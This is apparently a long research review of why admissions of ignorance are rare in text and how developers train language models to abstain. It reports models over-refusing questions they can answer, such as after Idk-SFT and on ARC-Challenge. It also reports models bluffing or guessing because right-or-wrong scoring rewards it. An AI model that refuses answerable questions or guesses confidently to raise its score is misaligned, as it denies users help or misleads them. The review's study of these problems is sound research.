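The closest we can get to counting silence on real forums is to count the questions that have no answers. *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2019) counts them on three sites in the Stack Exchange network, where users answer each other's technical questions. *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Question-Answering Process on Developer Forums* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does the same for forums that Twitter, eBay and Google ran for outside programmers. The percentages below are based on these counts.

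| Forum | Questions | Share without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, Java | 1,581,814 | 13.5% |
| Stack Overflow, Python | 1,236,748 | 14.2% |
| Super User | 380,940 | 19.3% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 315,924 | 22.0% |
| eBay | 6,204 | 43.2% |
| Twitter | 16,874 | 47.2% |
| Google AdWords | 23,731 | 47.9% |

Li and colleagues appear to have made a slip in writing that over half of the questions on each company forum went unanswered. The percentages they print, such as 52.8% for Twitter, match the share of questions that were answered. Their counts for eBay and AdWords are also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper they give larger numbers of answered questions for both, which would lower the unanswered share to 16% for eBay and 40% for AdWords. Only the Twitter count is the same in both places.

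Company staff dealt with 84% to 88% of the answered questions that Li and colleagues sampled. So Twitter had staff whose job included answering questions, but nearly half of the questions on its forum still got no answer.

These shares of unanswered questions are a poor measure of ignorance. Some questions go unanswered because they are unclear or dull, or because nobody who could help saw them. The shares also leave out readers who did not know the answer and stayed silent on questions that someone else answered. The Stack Exchange figures are probably too low, because the network automatically deletes some old questions that attracted no answers and little interest.

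Even if someone posts "I don't know" as an answer on Stack Overflow, it won't stay up for long, because the site's rules require an answer to attempt to answer the question. Users can flag a post as "not an answer", and reviewers then delete it. Wikipedia's sourcing rules have a similar effect. Editors must be able to support what they add with a published source, so someone who has found no information has nothing to add.

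Forums contain many admissions of ignorance, but they are in the questions. Nearly everyone who posted one of those 315,924 questions on Ask Ubuntu was admitting that they didn't know something. The replies lack such admissions, and they are the part of the exchange that an AI assistant has to write.

### When someone asks you in particular

People admit ignorance much more often when a question is put to them personally. In *Nanomentoring*, Drosos, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) took short questions about Microsoft Word and the design program Fusion 360 from online forums, choosing only those that had already received a response. They showed 20 of them to each of 28 people who had experience helping others with the software. Anyone who was stuck could press a button labeled "I have no idea what the next step should be". The helpers gave no answer in 48% of the 560 cases.

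Every one of these questions has a response on the original forum pages. A model trained on those pages would learn that such questions get answers, although experienced helpers could not answer them about half the time. The helpers may have given up on a few questions they could have worked out, because the researchers had asked them to be quick and a warning appeared after a minute. But they thought an expert could quickly answer 91% of the questions they saw, so they evidently did not think the questions were the problem.

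Amazon provides a rough natural experiment because it has emailed customers to ask whether they can answer another shopper's question about a product. In *Amazon wanting me to answer customers questions*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a customer explains that these emails lead to the site's odd replies, such as "I don't know" or "I haven't opened it yet". Other shoppers see the replies and wonder why anyone bothered to post them. A contributor to The Gadgeteer, a product review site, also blames the emails and guesses that people who get one feel they have to reply.

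Some people who don't know the answer to a question don't reply. In the thread *Why do people answer amazon product questions, "I don't know"?*, a customer describes an email about replacement wheels for a cart. She didn't know where to get them, so she decided not to reply, though she could see why someone else might think that was rude.

In *Investigating the Generative Approach for Question Answering in E-Commerce*, Roy, Balapanuru and colleagues (2022) searched customers' answers for admissions of ignorance such as "I don't know", "I have no idea" and "I can't say". In their training data, these phrases appeared in 3.04% of answers about sports and outdoor products and 3.64% of those about home and kitchen products.

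That is a small number. The emails go to people who are likely to own the product, and those who can't help may delete them, as the woman with the cart did. The count also includes answers from people who never got an email, and it misses admissions that are worded differently. *AmazonQA* (Gupta, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) includes a question from the same source about whether a product works on tall boots. One customer "imagines" that it does, and another has not used it on tall boots. Neither answer contains any of the three phrases. If Amazon emailed randomly selected buyers and recorded who ignored the email, it would have most of what Heckman's method requires.

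Staying silent is harder in a paid study. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), 53 crowd workers read a product description, which then disappeared from the screen. A search system asked them questions about the product, and they could reply "yes", "no" or "not sure". They were right 73.1% of the time, wrong 17.3% of the time and not sure 9.6% of the time. A second group of 48 people was wrong 12.2% of the time and not sure 9.5% of the time. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), a similar study, 26 workers were wrong 12% of the time and not sure 11% of the time.

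So these workers gave a wrong answer more often than they admitted doubt, even though they had a "not sure" button. In the first group, only about 36% of the replies that were not right admitted doubt. Some of the wrong answers probably came from confusing questions, since a small number of questions attracted most of them. The workers took 10.8 seconds on average to choose "not sure" and only 6.6 seconds to give a right answer, so they do not seem to have been satisficing (choosing "not sure" to save effort).

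The admission rates in these studies ranged from 3% on Amazon to 48% among the software helpers. They are a poor measure of how candid each group was, because some questions were much harder than others. But in the two laboratory settings the researchers could count every admission, since each question went to one person and the software waited for a reply.

### Conversation is full of "I don't know"

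Someone who can't answer a written question can simply read on, but in conversation they have to say something. If a friend asks you when the last train leaves, "I don't know" is often the easiest reply. The *Longman Grammar of Spoken and Written English* (1999) lists the phrase among the most common three-word sequences in English conversation. Film and television scripts imitate conversation, so the phrase is common in subtitles too.

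The history of chatbots strengthens the serious objection that people do leave a record of their ignorance. Around 2015, researchers trained neural networks on subtitles and Twitter exchanges to generate the next line of a conversation, and the networks produced "I don't know" far too often. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016), Jiwei Li and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft complained that such systems tended to give safe, commonplace replies like this one whatever the user had typed, and they tried to address the problem.

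The cause was partly that a program looking for the most probable reply can choose one that people rarely give. Suppose 2% of people asked "Where did you grow up?" reply "I don't know", while the other 98% name thousands of different places, none of them more than 1% of the time. "I don't know" is then the single most probable reply, so the program will choose it every time.

Li and colleagues changed how the program chose a reply. If *S* is the user's message and *T* a possible reply, their program looked for the reply with the highest value of log P(*T* | *S*) − λ log P(*T*). The first term is high when the reply is likely after this particular message. The second penalizes replies that are likely after any message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. It penalizes "I don't know" much more than "In Ohio".

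The Amazon data caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Roy and colleagues found phrases like "I don't know" in 3.64% of customers' answers about home and kitchen products, but in 16.31% of the answers generated by a model trained on them. For sports products, the share rose from 3.04% to 6.9%. The model was overusing a few common phrases it had picked up, not becoming more modest. It also began 35.64% of its home and kitchen answers with "I don't think so", which opened only about 2.4% of the customers' answers.

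Roy and colleagues thought "I don't know" was useless to shoppers, so they deleted questions with such answers from the training data and trained again. They judged quality mainly by how many words a generated answer shared with the customer's answer. This score improved for home and kitchen products and barely changed for sports, so a developer who relied on it would have had some reason to delete these answers rather than keep them.

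These early systems learned from plenty of examples of "I don't know", and they used the phrase whether or not they had an answer. People often don't mean it literally either. The linguist Amy Tsui showed in 1991 that they also say it to avoid disagreeing openly, to put off committing themselves or to soften what comes next. Someone who says "I don't know, I thought the film was a bit long" knows what she thought. Counting the phrase in subtitles therefore overstates how often people admit ignorance, although counting forum replies misses people who don't know.

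### Which texts lack admissions

People rarely admit ignorance in writing when they could have written nothing instead, as with encyclopedias, textbooks, manuals, most web pages and forum answers. They write these because they have something to tell, or believe they have. Admissions are common where someone has asked a question and expects a reply, as in interviews, court testimony, private messages, subtitles and the dialogue in novels. Answers to questions on Amazon fall somewhere in between.

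Scientific papers and news reports don't quite fit this division. They often state that something is unknown, such as the cause of a disease or a fire. But the writer is reporting that nobody knows, or that the authorities haven't said. This differs from admitting that she doesn't know something that others do.

Pretraining corpora are mostly web pages, books and code, so replies that admit personal ignorance are probably a small part of them. Nobody can tell from the text what share of the people who didn't know an answer said so, for the reason forums A and B illustrate.

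Hedging is different, because a person who writes "perhaps" or "I think" is still giving an answer. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, searched 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 old books for words and phrases that express certainty or doubt. The mix of expressions and the percentages writers used both differed a good deal between kinds of text. News articles contained "100%" exceptionally often, frequently in quotations from people who said they were completely sure, while "50%" was much more common in books and on Reddit than in scientific papers.

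Ulmer and colleagues also found that the expressions most common in these texts tended to be the ones commercial chatbots used most. The rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.53, where 1 would mean an identical order. The researchers suggest that the training data biases how models express uncertainty. That may well be true, but the correlations are weak evidence for it, because the list includes everyday words such as "will", "should" and "could" and rare ones such as "incontrovertibly". Almost any two samples of English would rank those in a similar order.

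In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families to say how sure they were when answering multiple-choice questions, and the base models expressed doubt more often than certainty. So if assistants rarely hedge, a shortage of hedges in the training text is unlikely to be the main reason. Zhou and colleagues do think that written internet text gives models too narrow a range of such expressions, and they suggest adding podcasts, news transcripts and conversations between friends.

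### Raters who prefer a plain answer

In the same experiment, the versions of these models trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than doubt. In this training, people pick the better of two replies. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies, such as "It's Nouakchott", scored 4.03 on average. Replies that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would learn to drop both "I'm certain" and "I think", but the penalty for "I think" would be larger.

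The human raters were much less severe on hedges than the reward model was. Zhou and colleagues looked at the human comparisons that OpenAssistant had used, and found hedges in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The reward model seems to have turned the raters' slight preference against hedges into a large penalty.

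The raters may also have rejected hedged replies because those replies were wrong more often. In the multiple-choice test, the chat models' hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether hedged replies in the comparison data were also less accurate, so the "bias against uncertainty" they describe is only one possible explanation.

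Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues that also found a preference for confident replies, both in another reward model and in a language model trained directly on human choices. But developers can evidently overcome this preference, since OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions on SimpleQA. The comparisons that Zhou and colleagues studied concern hedged answers, and raters may feel differently about a reply that gives no answer.

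### People who can ask an AI first

AI may now be reducing the number of people who admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a chatbot, which the researchers had picked to be one that got these questions wrong almost every time.

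In one experiment with 310 people, those without a chatbot declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult one. Across the groups that were not paid for accuracy, people without the chatbot got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. So some people must have given up a right answer, or one they would have reached, for the chatbot's wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when the chatbot was available.

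Paying people for accuracy made them decline questions a little more often. In a later experiment, participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. The share of questions they declined rose from 32% to 41% without the chatbot and from 2% to 8% with it. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and unpaid participants declined only 1% of questions.

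The 44% counted as declining includes people who left the answer blank or typed at random, as well as those who wrote "I don't know", so some of them would have left no trace on a forum. The larger effect on the written record may be that more people guess. Suppose readers of forum A start consulting a chatbot that is wrong about such questions, and the share of those who don't know but post an answer anyway rises from 2% to 4%. The number of wrong answers per question doubles to 32, and the share of replies that admit ignorance falls from 2.2% to 1.5%, even if the same number of people write "I don't know". Future models may then train on those replies.

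It is unknown whether people behave this way on real forums, and the experiments used advice that was nearly always wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. People who stop saying "I don't know" because they can ask such a chatbot may often be right to do so. The researchers have not yet tested how often people decline to answer when the advice is usually good.

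## The case for adding examples of ignorance to the training data

A language model learns how to reply to questions from example replies in its training text. If hardly any of them admit ignorance, the model learns to give "I don't know" a low probability, even when it doesn't have the answer. Developers could raise that probability by writing replies that admit ignorance and training the model on them.

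In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for adding examples of ignorance to the training data. They argue that a model picks up almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to respond. But the usual fine-tuning examples give the right answer to every question, including questions about things the model never learned. Zhang and colleagues think this teaches the model to guess, and that a model can't learn to say "I don't know" without practicing it.

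*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man called John Estes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer "When was John Estes born?" with "1987", but the model has never come across Estes. It has nothing to connect him with 1987, so it can learn little from the example except to answer a question about a birth year with a year.

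Rewards alone may not teach a model to say "I don't know". Reinforcement learning changes the probability of replies that a model already writes, so a model that never abstains is never rewarded for abstaining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one version of their experiment, they first rewarded only right answers, and the model stopped abstaining. They then rewarded abstention on questions it kept getting wrong, but it still never abstained. It finished with 55.5% of its answers right and 44.5% wrong.

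Survey researchers have long dealt with missing answers in a similar way, by going back to get them. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed mailing a questionnaire to everyone in a sample, then sending interviewers to a random subset of those who did not reply. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people return the form and 300 of them support a law. Interviewers then question 60 of the other 600 and find that 18 support it. Each of those 60 stands for ten nonrespondents, so the estimate of support is (300 + 10 × 18)/1,000, or 48%, compared with 75% among those who replied by mail.

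A developer could in principle do the same with forum readers who saw a question and didn't answer it, but researchers have instead asked the model questions.

### From wrong answers to training examples

In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues ask the model each question in a fine-tuning set once and compare its answer with the correct one. Every new training example contains the correct answer, followed by a question asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and then says whether it is sure.

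This standard version does not teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of answering. The example about John Estes would still contain "1987", so it would still train the model to state a fact it doesn't know, which Zhang and colleagues blame for confabulation. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later papers often call that version R-Tuning.

In a variant called R-Tuning-U, the model answers each question ten times. Zhang and colleagues measure how much the answers vary by calculating their entropy, *u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. If all ten answers agree, *u* is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. They add "I am unsure" to the half of the training questions with the highest *u*. This quota is arbitrary, because a model that could correctly answer 90% of the questions would still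 learn to output "I am unsure" for half of them.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* introduced a stricter method, Idk-SFT. The researchers had Llama-2-7b-chat, an earlier Meta model, answer each of 87,622 trivia questions ten times. If all ten answers were right, they used one of them in the training example for that question. Otherwise they used a fixed reply beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

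*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) also used ten answers per question, and compared three ways of turning them into training examples. The simplest method counts the model as knowing an answer if it is right often enough, and otherwise trains it to apologize for being unable to answer. The second also trains the model to state a confidence that matches its success rate. The third makes each of the ten attempts a separate example and replaces every wrong answer with the apology.

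Suppose a model has only weakly memorized facts about John Estes, and it answers 1987 in six of ten attempts and a different wrong year in each of the other four. The methods would treat this question quite differently from one another.

| Method | Test of whether the model knows | What it learns to reply |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | One attempt is right | "1987", then "I am sure" or "I am unsure" |
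| R-Tuning-U | *u*, here 1.23, is in the lower half | "1987", then "I am sure" or "I am unsure" |
| Idk-SFT | All ten attempts are right | The fixed refusal |
| Honesty, simple version | Enough attempts are right, say half | "1987" |
| Honesty, with confidence | The same | "1987", with about 60% confidence |
| Honesty, all attempts | Each attempt counts separately | "1987" six times, an apology four times |

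None of these labels is simply true or false, because a model that is right six times in ten has some knowledge of the answer. Whether it should abstain depends on how bad an error would be, and the developer makes that choice by setting the test.

Early results were encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters on questions that have no valid answer, such as ones that contradict common sense. The models refused to answer between 87% and 99% of them after R-Tuning, but at most 35% after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the prompt told them they could refuse. On questions with answers, the R-Tuned models were more accurate when they replied, although a fair comparison has to be made with the models answering the same share of questions.

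In the Idk-SFT study, a reply was truthful if it was either a right answer or a refusal of a question the model didn't know by the study's test. When the original model was told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, 66.9% of its replies were truthful. Fine-tuning raised this to 74.7%. Part of this gain comes from the test's strict definition of knowing. A model that gets a question right nine times out of ten is classed as not knowing the answer, so refusing the question counts as truthful.

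Those models are now far behind the best ones, but researchers kept using the methods. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied R-Tuning to models that look up documents before answering, citing the method's broad adoption. By 2026, Gao and colleagues were trying to beat R-Tuning, their baseline, with reinforcement learning.

### People who do not exist

The questions a model can answer don't reveal what it has seen in training, because it may miss a question about something in its corpus or guess the answer to one about something that isn't there. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing people.

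Liu and colleagues' method, Prereq-Tune, uses small sets of extra parameters that a developer can train separately and then plug into a model or remove. They first train one set, the "knowledge" module, on facts about invented people, with several paraphrases of each fact. They then freeze it and, while it is plugged in, train a second set, the "skill" module, to answer questions. Finally, they remove the knowledge module, so the model has to answer real questions from what it learned in pretraining.

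One way to teach abstention is to train a skill module with several knowledge modules that contain different facts. Suppose one knowledge module contains the birth year of the fictitious Avery Linwood and another does not. If the first is plugged in, the model should answer "When was Avery Linwood born?" with the year. If the second is plugged in, it should answer "I don't know". Because the question is worded the same both times, the skill module has to decide whether to abstain based on what the rest of the model contains.

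This only works with invented facts, because the model might have learned a real person's birthday in pretraining even if Liu and colleagues left it out of a module.

They also tested the John Estes argument directly by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to write biographies and checking the claims in its biographies of real people. After ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, 32.7% of the claims were correct. After the same kind of training on invented people, without the knowledge modules, only 15.4% were correct. Adding the modules raised this to 45.3%, although the biographies contained fewer claims (16 on average, compared with 21 after ordinary fine-tuning). So training a model to state facts it has not learned can make it confabulate more.

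The effect on abstention was much smaller. Compared with R-Tuning, which labels real questions as known or unknown, Liu and colleagues' method reduced abstentions on questions the model knew from 35.5% to 33.6%. It raised abstentions on questions the model didn't know from 85.3% to 85.6%. Even though the researchers controlled exactly which invented facts the model had seen, the model still abstained on a third of the real questions it could have answered. Mistakes in the labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of over-abstention, unless the skill transfers poorly from invented people to real ones.

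### Whose ignorance the new examples record

The new examples these methods add record what one model gets wrong. They contain no information about how many silent readers knew the answer, so they do not restore the admissions of ignorance that the corpus lacks.

Actually surveying the silent readers would be worse for this purpose. If all thousand readers of the hypothetical forum A had replied honestly, 800 would have written "I don't know", and a model that imitated them would abstain on four in five such questions, whatever it knew. Hansen and Hurwitz followed up with people who had not replied to find out what those people thought, but a developer needs to find out what the model can answer.

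Developers would therefore need labels made for their own model even if the web were full of admissions of ignorance. The Idk-SFT study also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on examples based on what Mistral and Baichuan got wrong. Truthful replies fell from 74.7% with Llama's own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. Mismatched knowledge isn't the only cause of the drop, because both borrowed sets contained more refusals than Llama's own, which made the model more cautious in general.

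### Deleting, repeating or rewriting

If a model confabulates because it learned from bad examples, deleting them might be enough. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares deletion with giving good examples more weight and with rewriting the replies.

They began with 64,000 fine-tuning examples and scored each with an influence function, which estimates how a small increase in an example's weight would change some behavior of the trained model. The behavior was abstention, measured by *f*, the model's average log-probability for abstaining replies to 300 questions. The score is −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the model's error on the example, ∇*f* shows how *f* changes with the model's parameters, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training error. A positive score predicts that more weight on the example would make the model abstain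 more.

Luo and colleagues then took the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which they call "helpful", and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which they call "harmful". In one harmful example, a person asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", which practically offers "I don't know" as an answer. The reply in the training set is instead that they share "atmospheric and thematic similarities", which teaches the model to bluff.

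Deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones did not reliably increase abstention, and sometimes reduced it. Replacing the replies with general admissions of ignorance, such as one ending "so I am unable to provide a useful response", increased abstention in all four models tested. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original examples | 1,600 random replies rewritten | "Helpful" replies rewritten | "Harmful" replies rewritten |
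|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Luo and colleagues show how deletion and extra weight affect abstention only as curves, but they give figures for a parallel experiment on refusing harmful requests. On one set of manipulative prompts, OLMo2-7B scored 0.792 for safety when trained on the original examples. Rewriting the helpful replies raised the score to 0.880, while doubling their weight left it at 0.779 and deleting the harmful examples at 0.784.

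This is good evidence that a model needs to see the reply it should give. Deleting a bluff removes a bad example but doesn't show the model what to say instead. The choice of questions also matters, since rewriting the replies to random ones had much less effect.

Liu and colleagues' results on deletion are mixed too. One method they compared, fine-tuning a model only on subjects it already knew, raised the share of correct claims from 32.7% to 41.2% in biographies but lowered it from 69.9% to 65.9% in answers about medicine.

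When Luo and colleagues rewrote the harmful replies, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. They also never checked whether the model could answer the 1,600 questions, so the new replies aren't based on actual ignorance, either a writer's or the model's. Their tests used questions that cannot be answered reliably, for instance because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false, so the gains may not extend to facts that a model hasn't learned.

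### A few examples before the rewards

Developers can also use examples of abstention to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Its questions are clear, but some lack information needed to answer them. One defines a number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*.

Liang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write about 4,600 examples. When a question has no answer, the reply abstains, then explains what is missing or asks for it. They fine-tuned their model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers, justified abstentions and correct explanations. They also tried each stage without the other.

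| Version of the model | Abstains when it should | Abstains and explains correctly | Abstains when it shouldn't | Answers correctly when it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the 4,600 examples | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Rewards only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Examples, then rewards | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

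The original model could already say "I don't know", but it did so twice as often when it shouldn't as when it should. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, were enough to make it abstain on most unanswerable questions, and rewards alone worked even better. This weakens the claim that a model can't learn a reply it has rarely seen. Together with the results from Gao and colleagues' model, which had stopped abstaining, it suggests that rewards need a few abstentions to reinforce, but not thousands of new examples.

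The examples did help with the explanations. About 71% of the fine-tuned model's justified abstentions came with a correct explanation, compared with 13% for the model trained only with rewards. We would expect examples to teach this well, because a model trying replies at random will often produce "I don't know" but seldom a correct account of what a question leaves out.

Adding more examples had mixed results. When Liang and colleagues added examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written for the reinforcement learning questions, their model abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions. But mistaken abstentions rose to 24.1%, and right answers fell to 47.1%, below the original model's score.

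### Labels that go out of date

Gao and colleagues object that R-Tuning determines what a model knows before training begins, although training can change what the model knows. If the model learns to answer a question that the developer has marked as unknown, the example teaches it to say "I don't know" when it could answer.

How much this matters depends on the training method. In their experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 38.7% to 56.3%. Labels made before that training would have been wrong for many questions by the end. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions raised the score only to 40.0%, so the labels probably stay fairly accurate through a single round of fine-tuning, unless gains on some questions offset losses on others.

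A developer can address this objection by retesting the model and making new labels. Yang and colleagues already describe alignment as a series of rounds, each starting from the latest version of the model. Ten attempts at each of 87,622 questions come to nearly 900,000 short answers, which is a lot for a university group but not for a large AI company.

Gao and colleagues' method makes new labels continuously during reinforcement learning by checking whether any answer in the current batch of attempts is right. It did better than R-Tuning, but it also trained with rewards instead of fixed examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fresher labels.

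Whether a model that looks things up can answer a question also depends on the documents it finds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* therefore also fine-tunes models with documents in the prompt, training them to answer if those documents let them and refuse otherwise.

All of these experiments add admissions of ignorance after pretraining. Adding them to the pretraining corpus would make the labeling problem much harder, because nobody can tell before pretraining which questions the model will get wrong afterward. The safest admissions to add would be replies to questions that no one can answer. Those could make "I don't know" more familiar to the model, but wouldn't teach it to recognize which other questions it can't answer.

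### Too much caution, and new kinds of question

Over-abstention, in which the training also teaches a model to refuse questions it can answer, is the more serious problem. After Idk-SFT, Llama-2-7b-chat refused about 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. These refusals covered 19% of all the test questions.

Part of the reason may be that the refusal is always the same sentence. More than half of the trivia questions failed the strict test, so they all had that sentence as their target, while each right answer appeared only a few times. The chatbots trained on film subtitles overused "I don't know" for a similar reason.

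A partial remedy is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. The Idk-SFT researchers marked the right answer as better for questions the model knew, and the refusal as better for questions it didn't. Right answers rose from 28.6% of all questions to 39.3%, but justified refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. On Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, this training lowered the share of truthful replies from 69.9% to 66.5%. Using a larger model also helped, with Llama-2-70b-chat mistakenly refusing only 11% of all questions after Idk-SFT.

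Yang and colleagues proposed measuring both kinds of mistake. Their "over-conservativeness" score is the share of questions the new model declines among those the old model got right. "Prudence" is the share it declines among those neither model answers correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that always abstains therefore scores one half, and so does one that never abstains.

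Gao and colleagues reran R-Tuning and tested how a model's caution carries over to new material. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, then tested it on trivia, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). In the table, "before" is the original model prompted to abstain when unsure, and risk is the share of a model's answers that were wrong.

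| Test | Right answers, before and after | Abstentions, before and after | Risk, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7%, 24.8% | 6.0%, 56.8% | 59%, 43% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6%, 55.4% | 1.3%, 35.9% | 27%, 14% |
| BioASQ | 55.8%, 27.9% | 0.3%, 65.6% | 44%, 19% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7%, 10.3% | 0.3%, 87.8% | 18%, 16% |

The model did very badly on ARC-Challenge. It declined nearly nine in ten questions, and its few answers were hardly more accurate than before, so it was abstaining almost at random. It was also far too cautious on biomedical questions, but its risk there fell by more than half. The unfamiliar multiple-choice format seems to have caused more trouble than the unfamiliar subject. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B handled the format better. Its share of correct answers on ARC-Challenge fell from 88.0% to 52.6%, but its risk also fell, from 11% to 4%.

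Zhang and colleagues had been more optimistic, calling refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. When they trained models on five sets of questions at once and tested them on a sixth, R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did. When they trained on a single set, the results on new subjects were less consistent, and on one of the two sets LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues also trained on only one set, so more varied examples, including some multiple-choice questions, might have prevented the collapse on ARC-Challenge.

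### A phrase or a judgment

A model might also learn which kinds of questions get a refusal without learning anything about what it knows. It could decline questions about obscure people because most such questions in its training set were answered "I don't know". That would often be the right decision, but the model would also decline questions about obscure people it did know about.

A model can learn to admit ignorance out of habit, and fixed wording makes this harder to detect. The Idk-SFT researchers' program counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained their standard sentence. They had to relax the rule for one model, which sometimes reworded the sentence when asked about invented entities. Luo and colleagues used 80 different admissions to avoid depending on one phrase, but they deliberately made these general enough to fit any question, so a model could still learn to use them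 out of habit.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with invented people is the best answer to this objection so far, because the same question sometimes gets an answer and sometimes "I don't know". They also taught a model an intermediate reply, "I think it might be ...", using only invented people. When they asked it about real people, it tended to answer plainly about those with popular Wikipedia pages and to hedge or abstain on those with less popular ones. The model may be drawing on how familiar a subject is to it. But it might also infer fame from a name or a question, so the test would be more convincing with obscure subjects that the model can reliably answer questions about.

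## The case for changing what training and tests reward

A developer can teach a model to say "I don't know" and then undo that training by scoring its answers in a way that rewards guessing. If an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who wants a good mark never leaves a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are nearly always in this position. They think pretraining makes some confabulation unavoidable in a base model, but that it persists after later training because of how answers are scored.

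### When a guess costs nothing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the answer can still give one that might be right. That guess earns more than 0 on average, while abstaining always earns 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, however little the model knows. The same is true of a model that can search the web, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

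Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. When unsure, Model A says so and never makes things up, while Model B guesses. Model B gets the higher score, so anyone who chooses between them by that score will pick Model B.

The proof is about scores, which can affect a model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward and changes the model directly. A public benchmark affects a model only indirectly, through developers who use it to decide which version to release or what to work on next. In their plain-language companion to the paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not themselves cause confabulation.

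### How ten leading benchmarks score "I don't know"

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined the tests on two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, along with SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which have their own leaderboards. Nine of these ten tests grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for example, consists of 2,294 software problems taken from GitHub, and a model's patch either passes the tests or fails. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option, so their creators would have to change the questions as well as the scoring to reward abstaining.

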